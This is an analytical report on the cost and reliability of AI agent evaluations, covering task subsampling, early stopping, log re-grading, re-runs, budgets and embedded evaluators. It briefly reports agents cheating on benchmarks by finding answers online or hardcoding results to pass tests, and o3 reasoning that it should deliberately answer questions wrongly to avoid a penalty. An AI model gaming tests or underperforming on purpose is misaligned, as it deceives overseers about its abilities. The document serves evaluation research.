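Choosing between two agents can also take more tasks than a ranking of many agents suggests. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed published results to find what share of the tasks a partial run needed to reliably pick the same winner as the full benchmark. The share was 15% on AppWorld, 25% on τ-bench and 90% on SWE-bench Verified. On SWE-bench Lite, even 95% was not enough. However, Huang's strictest test counts a lead of one task as a win, and a lead that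 small would often disappear if someone repeated the full run. When an agent had to lead by 5 or 10 points, SWE-bench Lite needed fewer tasks.

### Newer ways to save

Several methods from 2026 need fewer past results or save money in other ways. Asgari and colleagues tested methods for estimating scores, and the most successful one needs no past results. It groups tasks by visible features, such as the code repository, the length of the description and whether it includes an error message, then takes one task from each group in turn. With 100 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, it estimated GPT-5.2 Codex's score to within 0.8 points and cut the cost from $225 to $47. But it was less accurate than random sampling on USACO's programming contests, with a median error of 13.8 points compared with 4.2.

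Shi and colleagues keep every task but stop an attempt once its result looks predictable. They trained two small classifiers on past agents' attempts, one to predict success and the other to predict failure. The classifiers use signs such as repeated commands, error messages and test results. On SWE-bench Verified, stopping at 95% confidence cut steps by 26% and tokens by about 30%, and changed each agent's score by 1.1 points on average. Stopping at 75% confidence cut steps by 63%, but the average change in score rose to 4.1 points.

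The errors can lower the scores of the best agents. On two of the three benchmarks, the success classifier was too unreliable or too rarely confident to use for rankings, so only the failure classifier could stop an attempt. Stopping an attempt as a failure can lower an agent's score but never raise it. On TerminalBench, when the classifier had not been trained on attempts by the same model, the top three agents lost 1.2 to 4.6 points. A new model that recovers from situations where older models always failed could lose more. The method is therefore better suited to a developer comparing minor changes to an agent than to an evaluator looking for a new model's limits.

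A tester can also stop the whole evaluation early by using *confidence sequences*, which are wider than ordinary confidence intervals but stay valid however often the tester looks. *AV-AIVAT* (2026) uses this method. Stopping as soon as an ordinary interval shows a significant result is unreliable, because each check is another chance for luck to produce a false difference. With ten evenly spaced checks, the chance of declaring a difference between two equal agents rises from 5% to about 19%. The 74-fold saving in the paper's title comes from games with hidden information, and there is no reason to expect as much on software tasks. Confidence sequences would work for any benchmark if the tester runs the tasks in random order.

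### Looking for rare failures

None of these savings help much with behaviour that is rare but serious. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that does something catastrophic 1% of the time would still have an excellent average. A tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing such behaviour even once. That costs about $550 at the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, but about $43,000 at $144 per attempt. If the behaviour occurs once in 1,000 attempts, both costs are ten times as high.

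Testers can find more failures by choosing tasks that agents are likely to fail. On SWE-bench Verified, Asgari and colleagues had a language model pick the tasks it judged hardest, and agents failed 53% of them, compared with 27% of a random sample. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that also uses results as they come in. It scores each of 70 airline scenarios by how much harm a failure would do, so an irreversible payment counts for more than looking something up. After each attempt, it updates its estimate of where failures are likely and chooses the next scenario accordingly. In a replay of 824 recorded attempts, 50 attempts chosen this way found 86% of the failures that a perfect search could have found, weighted by harm, compared with 25% when the 50 attempts were spread evenly.

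A search like this can't show how often an agent fails in normal use, because it is designed to pick the worst cases. It also depends on someone having recognised the harmful scenarios in advance. A tester who also needs a failure rate should set aside part of the budget for a random sample of tasks and calculate the rate from that sample alone.

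## Checking someone else's result on a limited budget

A group that doubts a published agent score can start by grading the original attempts again, if the testers saved *logs*, the step-by-step records of what the agent did. It can also re-run a random sample of the tasks, or all of them. The table lists these checks from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What it can find | What it misses | What the testers must publish |
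|---|---|---|---|
| Re-grading saved attempts | grading bugs, faulty tasks, cheating, wrong costs | lucky runs, unpublished runs | full logs, final answers or files, grading code and its version, token counts and prices |
| Re-running a sample | large errors in the score, gaps in the published method | small errors, rare failures, most grading bugs | all of the above, plus the exact model version, effort setting, scaffold and token budget |
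| Re-running everything | smaller errors in the score | most grading bugs and faulty tasks | all of the above, plus every task and its environment |

### Grading the same attempts again

In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) checked two public leaderboards in a few days without running an agent or calling a model. One was the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL). On the airline tasks that involve the customer database, HAL's general-purpose agent scored 13 points lower than an agent built for the benchmark. A reader could easily conclude that general-purpose agents are worse at specialised work.

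The gap arose because the benchmark grades a conversation only after it formally ends, for example when the agent hands the customer to a human or the simulated customer sends a stop signal. The general-purpose agent often sent a closing message and quit, so only 51% of its attempts were graded, compared with 98% for the specialised agent. HAL recorded the ungraded attempts as failures. When Liu graded them, the general-purpose agent's success rate rose from 30% to 43% and the gap disappeared.

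Most of the gain came from tasks that an agent can pass by leaving the database unchanged. On tasks that require a change, the pass rate rose only from 28% to 33%. Re-grading made the comparison fair but couldn't make the benchmark's rules stricter.

Liu also found that HAL had counted many model calls twice when calculating costs. HAL reported exactly double the true cost for 70 of 134 runs and the correct cost for 46, so the error also distorts comparisons between agents. HAL's team confirmed the problem and posted a warning, but by 3 November 2026 it had not recalculated the costs. Budgets based on HAL's published costs, including the ones Ndzomga collected, may therefore rely on some figures that are twice the real amount.

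Even when the software works as intended, a result can depend on the scoring rule. In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) changed only the definition of a pass for a fixed set of MLE-bench results, and the success rate fell from 34.2% to 13.3%. They also examined 50 popular software projects for training and testing models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped attempts next to its score. They want evaluators to publish the full record of each attempt, the scoring rule and a list of what the score leaves out.

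Re-grading can introduce new errors. Liu used the official tool of the second leaderboard, τ²-bench, to re-grade four files of telephone-support tasks. The tool misidentified the type of agent and rebuilt the test environment without the customer's tools. The scores fell by 59 to 82 points, yet the tool printed a result without reporting a problem. Liu's first count of ungraded attempts was also too high. A group can guard against such errors by testing its method on attempts whose grades nobody disputes. Liu's corrected method reproduced the recorded grade for all 1,951 HAL attempts that had reached the grader.

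### What reading the logs has caught

A correct grade can still mislead if the agent found a shortcut or the task was impossible. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three HAL benchmarks, then checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, the agent found the expected answers online, either in the benchmark's own files or in a paper. On two benchmarks for scientific programming, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests.

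HAL withdrew one of its scaffolds because a similar search of the airline benchmark's logs found leaked test data. The leak was in the benchmark's official code, so any group that used the same scaffold would have had the same problem.

Other faults can lower scores. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent encountered at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashed browser or a missing file. Hugging Face gives this as 40% of all runs, but the paper's figure covers only failures. The obstacles may not have caused all of those failures, because agents can also encounter them on tasks they complete. On the two scientific benchmarks, for example, nearly every attempt included a failed tool call, even when the agent succeeded.

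In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used logs to look for faulty tasks in the airline benchmark. They started with tasks that agents almost never solved, especially those where stronger agents did worse than weaker ones. A language model then compared each log with the expected answer, and the researchers checked every task themselves. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors.

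Removing those tasks raised the average share of tasks that agents solved in all five attempts from 20.8% to 40.0%. Almost all of the increase came from the total falling from 50 tasks to 25, since agents reliably solved about 10 both before and after. That fits with the removed tasks being broken. However, a search that starts with tasks no agent solves will tend to miss faults that make a task too easy.

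Reading logs is quick only if the reader knows what to look for. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) recommends deciding on the purpose first, such as finding out whether the evaluation worked as intended. Kirgis and colleagues add that the purpose determines how much proof is needed. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that an agent sometimes deletes a database. Estimating how often it does so also requires comparing the language model's labels with human ones.

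### What a re-run adds

A reader can't tell from the logs whether a score was lucky, or whether the testers ran the benchmark five times and published the best result. Someone has to run the agent again to find out.

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) re-ran three models on 14 of the question-and-answer tests in HELM, the Stanford benchmark, and compared the results with the official records question by question. On one test, HELM's records contained blank answers from the Pythia models, each scored zero, but the same models produced answers in the re-run. On another, the two runs used different questions from the same source. Finding the cause of such differences requires the individual answers as well as the final scores.

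Agents are harder to re-run faithfully. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers changed the version of a model without notice and kept the same name. A change to OpenAI's API also broke several of their scaffolds. A lower score in a re-run is therefore weak evidence against the original result until the group has ruled out differences in the model, scaffold and settings.

The tasks also have to suit the question. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released, METR (2026) ran it on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved, and METR concluded that it needed harder tasks to find the limit. A set of especially hard tasks can reveal a new capability, but a group checking an average score needs a random sample.

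A full re-run can detect smaller errors than a sample can, but if it uses the original grading code, it will usually repeat the original mistakes. Someone who had paid to repeat HAL's airline test with HAL's software would probably have found the same false gap between the two agents.

### What $10,000 can check

For some benchmarks, $10,000 is enough. It would pay for 13 runs of GPT-5.5 on SWE-bench Verified at $760 each, or one run of o1 on PaperBench. Checking a result is harder when the group can't afford to repeat it in full.

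Suppose a developer reports that its agent solved 70% of 300 tasks, with one attempt at each. An attempt costs $60, so a full re-run would cost $18,000. Each log contains about 900,000 tokens, and a language model can read it for $3.60 at half of Claude Fable 5.2's input price, the usual discount for batches. Grading a saved result with a model costs about $1. The group could divide its money as follows:

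| Step | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grade every saved result again | 300 × $1 | $300 |
| Try out search questions on 30 logs, three times | 90 × $3.60 | $324 |
| Search every log | 300 × $3.60 | $1,080 |
| Re-run 100 random tasks | 100 × $60 | $6,000 |
| Repeat suspicious tasks and replace broken attempts | 38 × $60 | $2,280 |
| Total | | $9,984 |

If luck accounts for half the variance, as it did for one agent on SWE-bench Verified, the 100 re-runs give the group an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 13 points. Spending the whole $10,000 on re-runs would lower the detectable gap to about 10 points, and a full re-run for $18,000 would lower it to about 7. The extra precision isn't worth leaving the logs unread, because grading faults alone produced a 13-point gap on HAL.

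The group should keep the suspicious tasks out of its estimate of the score, because it chose them for looking wrong. The budget leaves out staff time. Setting up an unfamiliar benchmark can take a week, and people have to confirm whatever the language model finds in the logs.

Missing information can make the plan impossible. Without logs, the group can only re-run tasks. Without the scaffold or token budget, it can test a similar agent but can't say much about the published one. Without token counts and prices, it can check the score but not the claimed cost.

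### Why HAL stopped adding models

HAL came close to providing everything such a group would need. Its team published encrypted logs of every attempt, along with a script to decrypt them. The encryption was meant to stop automated scrapers from feeding the answers into new models' training data. In October 2025 the team planned to keep testing new models for two years, but it has since paused these updates to focus on measuring reliability, according to Princeton University's *HAL* website. Liu reports that the team also archived the project's code in July 2026.

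The notice doesn't mention money, but Hugging Face connects the pause with cost, arguing that headline scores are still too noisy and that reducing the noise is expensive. Money may well have played a part, since running each task eight times would have cost about $320,000. There was also a good scientific reason to stop, because a longer list of single-run scores would not have shown whether agents could repeat their successes.

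Automatic scores can be unreliable. According to the website, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.8% on CORE-Bench Hard with automatic grading and 95.5% when people graded it, a difference of about eight of the 45 tasks. The team then declared the benchmark solved.

### Whether cost confines evaluation to developers

In its Hugging Face article on rising costs, the EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation, argues that universities, government safety institutes and journalists are now limited more by money than by technical ability. Running six models three times each on PaperBench would cost more than $150,000, which few academic budgets can cover. The coalition says that if only the largest companies can afford statistically reliable results, the companies that build AI systems will also do most of the evaluating.

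The data that outsiders share contains some evidence of this. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) analyses 29,923 HAL attempts by 54 models, but only nine of the models appear on every benchmark. It attributes the many missing combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark to the cost of running agents.

METR also says that "limited capacity" makes it skip some releases, but its description of the work suggests that it mainly lacks staff time. METR's *Updates* report that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Its usual 1,000 attempts would cost $144,000, about 0.2% of that sum, even at $144 per attempt, which is a high estimate for a suite with many short tasks. More money could pay for more staff, but skilled evaluators take time to find and train.

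A common reply to the coalition is that evaluation is cheap compared with training. HAL's $40,000 is less than 0.1% of the $50 million to $100 million that training a frontier model can cost. Developers can therefore easily afford to test their models, and perhaps to pay for outside tests, but the comparison doesn't help a university group that can't afford either training or evaluation.

A better reply to the coalition is that some organisations besides developers can pay for evaluations. Artificial Analysis spent more than $16,700 evaluating Claude Fable 5.2, and Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million a year. But the cost favours a small number of well-funded organisations, which decide what to test and how much to publish. The coalition's argument is strongest for repeated runs of long agent tasks and weakest for checking a single result, which a group can often do by reading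 logs and re-running a sample.

### Whether waiting makes a re-run cheaper

Groups short of money could also wait, since the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 13 each year. After a year, the $18,000 evaluation in the example might cost between $1,400 and $3,600 on the cheapest model that scores 70%. This would help someone who wants to know whether any model can do the tasks, but it would not show whether the original agent scored 70%, because the group would be testing a different model.

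Checking the original score means running the original model, and the price of a closed model rarely changes. Kapoor and colleagues say that model prices change often and dramatically, but they give only one example, an 80% cut in the price of OpenAI's o3. That may be the only such change that Gundlach and colleagues found. A cut that large would reduce the cost of the re-run from $18,000 to $3,600, but the group could not predict it. At the average decline of 10% a year that Zhu measured, the re-run would still cost $16,200 after a year.

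With an open-weight model, the group can move to a cheaper host or rent its own machines, but it has to make sure it is still testing the same model. Some hosts save money through *quantization*, which stores a model's weights with less precision and can change its answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different hosts, could by default send them to versions of the same model with different precision. A cheap re-run therefore needs a fixed host and a stated precision.

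### Shared logs, free credits and public money

The coalition's preferred remedy is for evaluators to share results so that they don't pay for the same runs several times. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each test the same model on the same benchmark, and almost none publish results that the others can reuse. The coalition's database, Every Eval Ever, stores scores from many sources in one format, with individual answers where available. By May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing them would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, before the added cost of agents or repeated runs.

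Hugging Face suggests that if expensive runs were reused just once, the savings would exceed those from every method of shortening benchmarks. That seems too optimistic for agent tests. One reuse halves the cost per group, while Ndzomga's filter already cuts the cost of a run by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. Reuse has a clearer advantage on benchmarks that involve training models, because those benchmarks are hard to shorten.

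Many of the shared records also lack the details a reader needs to reconstruct the test and check the score properly. In 98% of the database's rows, the service or software that ran the model is missing or unknown. On average across the 31 source formats, weighted equally, only 23% of rows give the maximum number of tokens.

Shared logs let outsiders reach their own conclusions without asking the developer for permission or money. But outsiders still rely on the original testers to have included every attempt and recorded it correctly. Several studies of the same logs can also repeat the same error. For example, anyone who uses HAL's stored airline scores unchanged will count the ungraded attempts as failures.

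Free credits pay for new runs, but the developer can withdraw them, and they may affect which models a group tests. HAL thanks OpenAI and Google for credits, and its team skipped a run of an Anthropic model because of an estimated $20,000 bill. That model was unusually expensive, with an input price 12 times that of GPT-5, so the lack of credits may not be why the team skipped it. A group can reduce the risk of credits influencing its choice by selecting models before it asks for credits and by reporting who gave them.

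Public funding makes a group less dependent on developers. A fund of $1 million a year could pay for 100 checks at $10,000 each, excluding staff costs. But the group would then depend partly on the government, which may want to keep certain results secret or protect domestic companies. Grants that let researchers choose their targets and publish without approval would limit that influence. Whatever their funding, outsiders can test only what a developer lets them use.

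### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began giving some outsiders more access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools.

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as partners. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project in which six staff will investigate whether models try to undermine efforts to align or control them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

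These teams may see things that no amount of spending on API access would reveal. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because some of the worst risks could arise while the company is already using the model internally. The risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders can't test through an API. Apollo does this kind of work, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the argument is sound.

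The effect on independence is mixed. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally, but METR's team needs Anthropic's permission, equipment and workspace to do this job. Before the terms appeared, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was too close to the company and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it granted. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them.

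The publication terms have improved in at least one respect. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's August report under terms that let the company veto the whole review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Anthropic did redact the later assessment of its AI research, but METR had the right to disclose that it had done so and to say whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Apollo secured a similar right to explain the limits of its work at OpenAI.

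OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but welcomes the choice of partners and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to run it.

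An embedded team could confirm which model the developer tested to get a benchmark score and whether the developer left out any runs, but readers would still have to trust the team. EconoTimes reports a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, who said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Publishing the logs of ordinary capability tests would let other groups check them too, even if the developer had to withhold more sensitive material.

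### When more money does not help

Even with a million dollars, a group couldn't check the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report without a different agreement with the company, a law requiring disclosure, or another assessor who has permission to see it. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing private details from logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access to the rest.

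Hidden reasoning limits what even complete API logs can show. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 wrote in its reasoning that it should deliberately answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would bring a penalty. Someone who saw only the answers might have concluded that the model couldn't answer correctly. OpenAI hides this reasoning from API users, so they could pay to repeat the test and still not learn why the answers were wrong.

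Withdrawn models create the most lasting barrier. Once a developer retires a closed model, outsiders can't re-run it at any price unless the developer restores access. Until then, they can check the result only by using the original logs. They can still run an open-weight model on another machine if someone has kept a copy of the weights.
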